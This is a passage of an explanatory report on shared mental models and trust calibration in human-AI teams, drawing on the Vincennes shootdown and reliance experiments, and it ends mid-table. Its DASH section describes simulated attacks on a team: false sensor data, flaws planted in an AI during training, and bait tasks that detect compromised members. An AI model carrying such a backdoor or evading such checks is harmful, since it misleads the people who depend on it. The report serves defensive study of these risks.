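DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies of all-human teams and found that teams whose members had more similar mental models tended to perform better, no matter how the researchers measured the models. Teams with more similar models also tended to work together better, but only in studies that measured how members organised their knowledge, for example which parts of the task they saw as closely related. These are correlations, and good performance may explain some of the similarity, since a team that does well stays together and has more time to learn how its members think. They also don't show what happens when the shared model is wrong.

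### A team can agree and be wrong

*Similarity* is how far members' models match one another, and *accuracy* is how far they match the world. The two can vary separately:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar** | Everyone knows the bridge is out, and they plan the southern route with little discussion | Everyone believes the bridge is open, and they send the trucks north with little discussion |
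| **Different** | The photo analyst knows about the broken span and the radio analyst knows the hill road is clear, so they have to talk to put the plan together | The commander believes the bridge is open and the radio analyst believes that both roads are flooded, so they argue and may check |

A team is in the most danger when its members share a false belief, because to them it seems the same as sharing a true one. Work goes smoothly, members predict each other correctly, and nobody has a reason to check the belief. When members hold different false beliefs, their disagreement at least shows that someone is mistaken.

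### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The officers who directed the attack believed that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system:

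| | What the crew reported | What the ship's tapes held |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode II, with a code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s | Only Mode III, which airliners use and military aircraft can use too |
| Altitude near the end | Falling | Rising, to about 12,900 feet |
| Speed | 445 knots in the ship's later report | About 380 knots |

The error began with a single identification signal, a Mode II reply. The identification supervisor had aimed a device that requests identification signals from aircraft at the airliner as it took off, then left the range setting on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Investigators concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground and reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 to all stations on an internal voice channel.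 Another operator labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen that the senior officers used. The screen did not show that the label came from one momentary reading.

One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the remark, but the aircraft's label did not change. In the last minute before firing, the crewman who coordinated tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending, though his console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what they already expect. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he read out the distance, which was falling, and he or his listeners mistook it for the altitude.

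The senior air-defence officer passed the report to the captain without looking at the console in front of him. He later said of the crew, "I had no reason to doubt them." Three other crew members also thought the plane was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that view independently. The large screen could not show altitude in real time.

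A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because of its path, its lack of radar emissions and past experience. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight and said they had told their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing this. The Sides was within radio reach and under the tactical command of the Vincennes captain, but its team's more accurate view of the aircraft did not change his.

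The reviewers disagreed about whether these errors caused the shooting. Crowe thought neither was critical, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain had little time. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found no negligence, but he thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system. All three were American officers without access to evidence held by Iran, such as the flight recorder. The case is good evidence of how a wrong model spreads through a trained crew, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without it.

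The false picture also persisted after the event. The ship's written report gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. According to the investigators, the supervisor who supplied that figure was remembering the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling towards the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry contradicted the first public account, in which the plane was diving outside its air corridor.

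Fogarty recommended a study of stress on crews who run such systems. The US Navy then started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. In *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace the programme to the incidents involving the Vincennes and the USS Stark. The Stark's captain had made the opposite mistake in 1987, when he judged an incoming aircraft harmless and it attacked. Making crews more suspicious would therefore have helped in the Stark's case but made the Vincennes's worse. TADMUS tested training and decision aids separately for its first seven years, then began to test them together. In a later talk, Salas said the programme's driving question was "How Do We Turn a Team of Experts into an Expert Team?" and listed shared mental models among the theories behind the programme.

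### What an AI member can share

Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2023), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, find it still unclear how the concept of a shared mental model changes when a team member is an AI system. Teams can use the concept without settling whether software has a mind. An AI system shares a model with its teammates to the extent that it holds the same facts about the task and the team, it can use them to predict what people need, and people can predict what it will do. All three can be tested. The map system in the convoy team passes only part of the first test, because it has facts about roads but none about who holds which photographs.

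In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) had five groups of people work with an AI on 12 map-based decisions. In some groups only the person or only the AI had a model of the other, in others both did, and one group worked with models that contained errors. Performance improved when both had models, while one-way models had both good and bad effects. When the AI had a model of how the user makes decisions, people opened fewer sources of information. Walsh counts this as saved effort, but in a team that might be receiving false reports, it could also mean fewer checks.

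When a team has more than one AI agent, the agents' team models also need to be compatible with each other. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) put one person in charge of two AI agents and found that incompatible team models made the agents' joint work worse.

Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Think Together!*, studied teams of three in NeoCITIES, a simulation in which members allocate scarce emergency services under time pressure. Some teams were all human, and others had one or two AI members. Both kinds of team developed a shared understanding over repeated rounds, and communication sped this up. Teams with AI members benefited particularly from messages about actions and from stating their goals explicitly. People trusted AI teammates less and felt that their team shared less understanding, but measures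 of how similar their mental models were gave inconsistent results. These findings suggest that designers shouldn't expect people and AI systems to pick up each other's intentions without being told, although the experiment was not about false information.

Agreement with an AI is also a poor measure of shared understanding. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to approve or abort Mars landings with advice from an AI. In the first of two studies, each with 90 people, the AI was always right, so more agreement meant better decisions. In the second, it was right in 60% of cases and failed in certain weather, so the ideal level of agreement was 60%. Participants who saw the satellite positions, weather and entry angle before judging the landing agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong than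 those who did not (p = 0.0006), but they still accepted about 40% of its mistakes. They also reported more effort. The background information was accurate and there was no deadline, which probably made the AI's errors easier to catch than they would be for a commander with little time and less reliable information.

### Learning where the AI goes wrong

The most useful thing to know about an AI teammate is when it errs. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2019) call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. People learn this boundary more easily when a short rule describes it and the AI's errors consistently fit that rule. An AI that fails on every night-time photograph may be easier to work with than a slightly more accurate one whose failures have no visible pattern.

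*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when the boundary between an AI's right and wrong answers moves. Online workers sorted objects on an imaginary assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting every answer would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, so workers could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

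Halfway through a series of 150 objects, the researchers raised the accuracy of the AI, Marvin, to 85%. Teams did better when the updated Marvin failed only on small blue squares. But when the update introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than with the old version, because workers kept trusting Marvin where it had previously been reliable.

The paper measures this with a compatibility score:

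compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In one of the paper's examples, a hospital system predicts which patients will return. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new errors fall on elderly patients, for whom the doctor has learned to trust it. If there are 1,000 patients and the old version was right about all 20 that the new version gets wrong, the new version still gets right 930 of the 950 cases that the old one did. Its score is therefore about 98%, even though all 20 errors are in the group where the doctor no longer checks. For this reason, it is best to calculate the score separately for the cases that people tend to accept without checking. The overall score can also be poor. In one test on predicting deaths in hospital, a new version that was better on a standard accuracy measure got right only 40% of the cases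 that the old one had.

An unannounced update is therefore itself an information threat, because it leaves people with an outdated picture of their teammate. A broken sensor can do the same. The convoy team may have learned over months that the map is reliable on bridges and poor on hill roads, but the frozen sensor has changed that without warning.

These experiments are old for AI research, and Marvin's errors followed simple rules that the researchers wrote. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, examines how different patterns of error affect teams and notes that little earlier research had compared them. Another recent experiment suggests that explaining how a system works is not enough. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes made ungrammatical suggestions. Those who had read about how the assistant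 worked understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more errors. A team briefing should therefore spend more time on examples of failure than on how the technology works.

### DASH, a shared model with built-in tests

All of these experiments assume that teammates are honest. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulates a team in which an attacker can take over any member except the command centre. The team has robot ground vehicles that photograph objects, an AI agent that classifies the pictures, and a human analyst whom the AI consults when it is unsure. No people took part, and the analyst is simulated with rules and probabilities, so the results show how the design behaves under the simulation's assumptions.

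Each member has an individual model with two parts. One covers the task, such as maps, targets and detections so far, and the other covers the team, such as roles, locations, workloads and trust scores. The command centre merges these into the shared model. It updates each member's trust score with this formula:

trust = (*C* + 10) / (*N* + 10) × e^(−0.001*t*)

*N* is the number of tasks the member has done, *C* is the number in which its result matched the consensus, and *t* is elapsed time. When trust in a member falls below 0.3, the command centre sends it a *bait task*, which looks like ordinary work but has an answer that only the centre knows. For example, a vehicle might have to photograph an object that the centre has placed. If the member passes, the centre resets that trust to 1. If it fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst.

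The formula raises trust when members agree, whether or not their answer is true. If the AI and the analyst both classify a tank as a truck, both gain trust, which puts them in the dangerous cell of the two-by-two table. The bait tasks compensate by testing accuracy directly, but the formula triggers them slowly. If *t* rises by one with each task, a new member that disagrees with everyone gets its first bait task after 23 disagreements in a row, and members that always agree would wait about 1,200 tasks. The design also includes periodic checks of the analyst using pictures with known answers. These routine checks matter more than the trust score for a team that might share a false belief.

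Trust also controls sharing. When one member has information for another, the chance that it sends the information in full equals the *recipient's* trust score. This keeps secrets from a member that may have been taken over, but it doesn't stop that member from sending false reports to everyone else. The AI provides some protection by processing pictures from trusted vehicles first. A team worried mainly about false information would also need to label or hold back reports according to the *sender's* trust score.

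The simulation measures the shared model with two indices:

quality = correct items shared / all items shared

coverage = items shared / items that members could have shared

In the earlier example of a team that receives 20 reports, two of them false, the indices would be:

| What members pass on | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A random half (nine true, one false) | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
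| Everything (18 true, two false) | 18/20 = 0.90 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| What remains after a check (16 true, one false) | 16/17 = 0.94 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

Both indices count every item equally, so quality can be 0.94 even when the one false report is critical, such as a report that the bridge is open. They also measure what members send, but not what anyone believes afterwards.

The simulated attacks included false sensor data from vehicles, hidden flaws planted in the AI during training, and manipulation of the analyst. In the standard setting an attack succeeded 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. Wan and colleagues ran 200 missions 100 times for each of four designs. The following approximate results are for a moderate attack rate (0.4) against the most vulnerable team they tested, where those chances rose to 60%, 40% and 20%:

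| Design | Missions that succeeded | Quality | Coverage | AI compromised | Analyst compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, defences and bait tasks (DASH) | Over 80% | 0.75 | 0.9 | 10% | Under 2% |
| Shared model and defences | 60% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 55% | 30% |
| Defences only | 20% | 0 | 0 | 80% | 65% |
| None of these | 10% | 0 | 0 | 95% | 90% |

Comparing the first two rows gives a reasonable idea of what bait tasks add in the simulation. It is harder to tell what the shared model adds, because the defences-only design also stops the AI from consulting the analyst. The zeros for quality and coverage mean that those teams had no sharing to measure. DASH cost about 50% more to run than the cheaper designs in this setting. The paper gives DASH's success at the highest attack rate as about 80%, 70% and 60% in different places, so the order of the designs is more reliable than the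 exact percentages.

### Putting a shared model together

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for building a shared mental model that holds up against false information. The steps below combine the findings above with ordinary reasoning.

**Decide what everyone needs to know.** Members don't need each other's expertise. They need to know who knows what, how each source fails, and what would show that the team's picture is wrong. For the convoy team, this fits on one page:

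| Source | Who knows most about it | How it fails | What would show that the picture is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge sensors and map | The technician who maintains the sensors | A sensor freezes and its bridge stays green | The reading stays exactly the same while the river rises |
| Drone photographs | Photo analyst | Shadow or cloud hides damage, or the picture is old | The water level doesn't match today's reports |
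| Radio and phone messages | Radio analyst | Someone impersonates the caller or repeats a rumour | The real warden, called back on a known number, denies sending the message |

The last column is the easiest to forget and the most useful under pressure. On the Vincennes, the aircraft's climb should have counted as evidence against an attack, and consoles all over the room showed that it was climbing. Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, especially when they arrive just before the decision to fire. The convoy team could similarly require someone to check how long ago a reading last changed before anyone sends trucks over a bridge.

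To check whether a team shares a mental model, each member should write down their answers separately before any discussion, or the others will adopt the first speaker's model. Questions about specific events reveal more than general ones. "What colour is the bridge on the map if its sensor dies?" is better than "Do you understand the map?", because people can say yes to the second and be wrong. The best way to check the AI system is to run a copy with a frozen sensor and look at the map, since the system's documentation, or its own description of itself, may not match what it does.

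**Score agreement and accuracy separately.** Suppose the three people in the convoy team answer four questions at six in the morning:

| Question | Commander | Photo analyst | Radio analyst | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is a bridge whose sensor has died? | Grey | Grey | Grey | Green, if it was open before |
| Who has the latest picture of the north bridge? | Nobody | Photo analyst | Nobody | Photo analyst |
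| Who can phone the village? | Radio analyst | Radio analyst | Radio analyst | Radio analyst |
| When did the bridge reading last change? | Minutes ago | Minutes ago | Minutes ago | At least three hours ago |

Three pairs of people answering four questions have 12 chances to agree, and they agree in 10 of them (83%). But only four of the team's 12 answers are correct (33%). The team would score highly on a survey that measured only similarity. The first and last rows are the ones to discuss, because everyone was confident but wrong.

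A new member, a new sensor or a software update can make part of the team's shared mental model out of date, so the team should check it again after such changes. After a software update, the team can run old cases through the new version and list those the system used to get right and now gets wrong. That list is more useful to the commander than an overall accuracy figure.

**A team's conversation can reveal mismatches during the work.** Questionnaires and later expert reviews come too late to help the mission in progress. *Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) proposes a framework that detects four types of mismatch between members' mental models from what they say to each other. A method like this can detect when the radio analyst uses "the crossing" to mean the ford while the commander uses it to mean the bridge. It is less useful when everyone shares the same false belief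 that the bridge is open, so someone still has to check the bridge itself.

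## Matching trust in each source to its reliability

The convoy team doesn't have time to check every report, so each member has to decide how much to rely on the map, the photographs and the voices on the radio. Human factors researchers have studied this choice for decades, mainly with one person and one machine. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from people tested individually, many of them online workers, and none of the experiments tested a whole team under attack.

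Much of this work goes back to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, which argues that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance" on a source. People's beliefs about a source shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes their intention to rely on it. They then act on the intention unless something prevents it, such as workload, lack of time or confidence in their own ability.

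People can rely on a machine too much or too little. *Misuse* is relying on a machine where it fails. When the navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* is rejecting a machine that works, as some paper-mill operators did with their automated controllers.

Besides calibration, Lee and See consider *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when a machine's capability changes. A commander's trust has poor resolution if they rate a sensor that is right 60% of the time 6 out of 10 and one that is right 99% of the time only 7. Trust also needs *specificity*, both to a function and to a time. The map may be good on bridges and poor on hill roads, and a commander should have trusted the sensor on the north bridge at two in the morning but not after three.

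### Following advice at the right rate

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question in 100 cases and is right in 80. A person follows it in 72 of those 80 cases and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. The person accepts 70% of the AI's errors, even though their trust looks close to calibrated, since they follow the AI in 86 cases and it is right in 80. If rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one, the person is right in 78 cases (72 + 6), two fewer than if they had always followed it.

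*Sensitivity*, written *d*′, measures how well someone tells good advice from bad:

*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers followed) − *z*(share of wrong answers followed)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this person, *d*′ is *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. A score of 0 would mean that they followed right and wrong answers equally often. Other people working with the same AI might do better or worse:

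| Person | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person above | 72 | 14 | 86 | 78 | 0.76 |
| Equally willing to follow, better at spotting errors | 78 | 8 | 86 | 90 | 2.21 |
| More cautious, no better at spotting errors | 52 | 7 | 59 | 65 | 0.77 |

The first two people follow the AI equally often, so a measure of average reliance would not distinguish them, although one makes 12 more correct decisions. Caution alone halves the number of errors that get through but rejects 20 more correct recommendations. That is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong recommendation is at least about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one (20/7), which may well be the case when a wrong recommendation could put a truck in the river.

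Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Thirteen reported over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, and eight reported under-reliance, meaning rejection of right advice. Twenty also collected ratings such as trust or confidence, but the review concludes that these don't necessarily reveal whether reliance was appropriate. About half of the experiments used a newer pair of measures that compare people's answers before and after they see the advice:

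relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose the person in the example was right at first in ten of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, and gave up the right answer in six of those ten. Their relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. They made the other eight errors before they saw any advice. The person needs another source of information to avoid those eight errors, and help sticking with their own correct answers to avoid the six.

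A team can collect these figures by having members record an answer before the advice appears. Collecting enough cases will take a long time because a good AI system is seldom wrong. Even with 20 wrong recommendations, a measured rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%.

### How trust lags behind a change

People also learn about a source as they use it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe that learning with a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two running totals. One total grows with each success and the other with each failure. If both start at 1, the mean of the curve, which stands for the person's trust, is

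trust = (1 + *a* × *s*) / (2 + *a* × *s* + *b* × *f*)

after *s* successes and *f* failures. The weights *a* and *b* are how much one success and one failure count. The figures below use *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so that a failure counts double:

| What the person has seen | Trust |
|---|---|
| Eight successes, two failures | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| The same, then three failures | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| The same ten results, then three failures that pass for successes | 12/17 = 0.71 |
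| 80 successes, 20 failures | 81/122 = 0.66 |
| The same 100 results, then three failures | 81/128 = 0.63 |

Three failures in a row may mean that the source has stopped working, in which case trust should be near 0. In the model it is still 0.45, because the eight earlier successes still count in full. Trust also adjusts more slowly as results accumulate. After 100 results, three more failures barely change it, and it would take 29 in a row to lower it to 0.45.

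All of this assumes that people find out about the failures. If three wrong readings from the bridge go undetected and the commander counts them as successes, trust in the dead sensor rises to 0.71.

A team can shorten the lag by counting only the last ten results. If three new failures replace three successes, leaving five of each, trust falls to 0.35, however long the earlier record was. But an unlucky run will sometimes look like a breakdown, and counting fewer results doesn't help with failures that nobody notices.

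Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats, with help from a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that to predict the rest, with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most people, the detector's failures affected trust more than its successes did. But some people's trust varied in ways the model could not predict, and four reported very low trust almost throughout.

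The model assumes that a source's reliability stays constant and that people learn the result immediately, but neither is true of the frozen sensor. If failures count double, the model also predicts that trust in a source that is right 80% of the time will settle at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67, below its true reliability. The extra weight on failures helps people react to a breakdown, but it also makes them undervalue a steady source. *TIP* (2023) extends this kind of model to trust that people pick up from their teammates.

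### What helps people tell good advice from bad

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies with 400 online workers. The tasks were hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimates of how many objects, such as jellybeans, were in a picture. People answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again for a small bonus. On the logic questions the researchers mixed right and wrong advice equally. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the uncertain words highlighted in red, or with the final answer left out so that they had to work it out from the reasoning. These are the results for logic questions where the person and the AI disagreed at first, with *d*′ calculated here from the published rates:

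| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

**Warnings.** The one-sentence reminder did best, and it was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates of following (p = 0.04). It did not significantly improve that ratio on the estimation task. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, and Bo and colleagues expect that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all groups, it rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after. People would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

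**Deciding before seeing the advice.** Everyone in this experiment decided first, yet people with plain advice still followed it in 56% of the cases where it was wrong and contradicted them. Writing down an answer first is therefore not enough by itself, but it may still help. Raees and Papangelis list *cognitive forcing*, a family of methods that includes deciding first, among the interventions with a positive influence, though they cite only one experiment for it. Either way, the record is needed to tell errors the AI caused from errors the person would have made alone.

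**Confidence displays** have had mixed results. In the experiment above, highlighting uncertain words made people reject more wrong advice, but they seemed to reject more right advice too. Raees and Papangelis classify showing the AI's uncertainty as having "no effect". In *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh suggest one reason why studies disagree. A low confidence score should make people rely less on that one recommendation, but it may raise their trust in the AI overall, since an AI that reports its uncertainty seems more trustworthy.

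To decide whether to follow an AI, people need to know how likely they are to be right themselves, as well as how likely the AI is. If the AI is 60% likely to be right, someone with a 50% chance of being right alone should follow it, but someone with an 80% chance should not. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated each person's chances from the rules that the person seemed to use on similar cases. They had 293 people predict strangers' incomes with AI advice. Designs that used both the person's and the AI's chances of being right led to more appropriate trust than designs that used only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong.

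A more basic weakness of confidence scores is that an AI system calculates them from its inputs, so a false input can produce a wrong answer with a high score. Parakh and colleagues propose to measure reliance by how often people accept high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice. By that measure, a commander who accepted "bridge open, 95%" from a map with a frozen sensor would score perfectly, even if the bridge was closed. The measure makes sense in their game because they picked scenarios in which confidence tracked the quality of the advice.

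A system can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines whether this makes people more receptive to the advice the system still gives. If so, it will also help an attacker whose false input leaves the system confident enough to give advice.

**Error feedback and training** have received less attention. Neither is among the common interventions in Raees and Papangelis's review. Guo and Yang's results support feedback indirectly, since most people's trust responded to results they could see, but their experiment had no group without feedback. On training, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes what an introduction leads people to expect from what they learn by experience. The Beta model suggests why this distinction matters. Suppose a polished demonstration sets the success total at 20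 instead of 1. Trust then starts at 0.95 (20/21), and three failures lower it only to 0.74 (20/27). Without the demonstration, the same failures would lower a newcomer's trust from 0.50 to 0.13. People would learn faster if the introduction included some of the system's failures, though this is a deduction from the model, not an experimental result.

### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Teams often check a fact because someone admits to not knowing it. If the radio analyst says she can't tell whether the bridge is passable, somebody will probably phone the village. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI advice affects such admissions.

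Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so following its advice could not count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could click for the AI's advice.

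Three larger experiments added money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining:

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
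| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI gave fewer correct answers and admitted ignorance less often, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. They were also more confident. In the first of these three experiments, their average confidence without payment was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people working alone.

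Money helped a little, in that people asked for advice less often and got more answers right when they had AI, but very few went back to declining. The rates in the table imply that paid participants who got advice on request and no reminders lost about 6 cents a question with AI and about 1 cent without it. Marcoccia and colleagues report a similar result from Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect.

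The effect is large and appeared in all five experiments, but the setting was extreme. The AI was wrong almost every time, and nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces how often people decline to answer by as much. More capable models often got most of the six questions right. The stakes were a few cents, and an analyst might behave differently when lives depend on the answer. A simple precaution would be to have members enter "don't know" as an explicit answer before they see the AI's advice, although these experiments did not test this.

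### The case against aiming at trust

Some researchers think trust is the wrong thing to work on, because people often rely on sources they don't trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students considered teaching staff more credible than AI but readily turned to AI, which was always available and would not judge them. One student who knew that AI makes mistakes admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." Conversely, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) notes that people who say they trust an AI may still rely on their own judgment for the final decision. It also cites earlier work in which calibrating trust did not by itself improve decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people coped best with the AI's errors in the conditions they trusted least, and warns that explanations can increase over-reliance.

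General attitudes to technology are no better a guide. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-made, with guidance that was right half the time. Among people who believed the guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from computer-made ones. By contrast, Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. A team leader who picked sceptics to watch the map might therefore be making a mistake.

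Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object on different grounds. They argue that calibrating trust requires a right answer to compare the advice with, a standard that doesn't shift, and a fixed set of options. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths is shorter and gets a correct answer, but the path has no shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust matched the AI's reliability perfectly, but the choice between accepting and rejecting the advice left out waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or asking someone with more experience. The convoy commander can match trust in the map to how often it is right about questions with definite answers, such as whether trucks can cross the north bridge. But nobody can look up the right answer to whether the convoy should leave at six,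 wait for daylight or send a scout car first, so advice on that decision can't be scored the same way.

Trust is still a useful concept. Lee and See never claimed that it determines what people do, and Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems. A team should measure reliance directly and ask about trust to explain that reliance. Two commanders who both follow the map would have the same reliance score, even if one believes in it and the other has doubts. The first needs to see where the map has failed, while the second needs more time or a second source and won't act differently after seeing a list of past failures. A leader can also ask about trust before anything has gone wrong, whereas over-reliance shows up only after the AI has made a mistake.

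### One false reading from a good source

Calibrating trust to a source's reliability cannot protect a team in the rare cases when a reliable source is wrong. Suppose the map is right in 98 of every 100 cases and the commander trusts it to that degree. When the sensor freezes, the map still shows the bridge as green. The commander's level of trust doesn't distinguish this case from the others, so without some other clue their sensitivity to the error is zero.

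An attacker can make this worse by choosing when the source fails. Suppose lives depend on the answer in five of those 100 cases, and the armed group corrupts the map's answers in two of those five. The map is then right in only 60% of the life-or-death cases, but it will still look excellent in the team's records because it is right 98% of the time overall.

Well-calibrated trust can lead a commander to dismiss a true warning. Suppose the sensor reading makes the commander 98% sure that the bridge is open, which is odds of 49 to 1. A villager then phones to say that the bridge is out, and villagers are nine times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. The call lowers the odds to 49 to 9, so the commander is still 84% sure that the bridge is open. Now suppose the commander notices that the reading has not changed for three hours while the river was rising. The 98% assumes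 a working sensor, so it no longer applies. If the commander ignores the reading and starts from even odds, the same call leaves a 10% chance that the bridge is open.

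## How trust shifts when teammates talk and when an AI misleads them

The commander may not know the villager who phones about the north bridge, and would then have no past calls to judge by. The commander will probably ask the radio analyst, who has dealt with the village for weeks. People also judge AI systems by what others tell them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that trust depends partly on reputation and on the talk that creates it, including gossip. This was the committee's own judgement, and its model of trust covered only two parties at a time. Most of the evidence in this section comes from later experiments on small human-AI teams with three or more members, which mostly worked in simulations and games.

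### What a teammate's rating does to trust

The Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP) model extends the Beta model of trust to teams with several people and several robots. It separates *direct experience*, working with a robot oneself, from *indirect experience*, hearing how much a teammate trusts it. As in the Beta model, a person's expected trust is α / (α + β), where α and β are the running totals of good and bad experience.

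After a session with the robot, both totals grow:

α rises by *s* × (share of successes)

β rises by *f* × (share of failures)

After a teammate reports a rating, only one of them grows. If the rating is above the listener's own trust,

α rises by *ŝ* × (trust in the teammate) × (rating − own trust)

and if it is below,

β rises by *f̂* × (trust in the teammate) × (own trust − rating)

The four weights *s*, *f*, *ŝ* and *f̂* differ from person to person, and researchers estimate them from people's ratings.

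Suppose the radio analyst has never used the program that spots damage in drone photographs. She starts with α = β = 1, so her trust is 0.5. The photo analyst, whom she trusts at 0.8, rates the program 0.9. With *ŝ* set at 2 for illustration, α rises by 2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.64, and her trust becomes 1.64/2.64 = 0.62. The same weights give these results for other listeners and ratings:

| Listener's own experience | Trust before | Rating heard | Trust after |
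|---|---|---|---|
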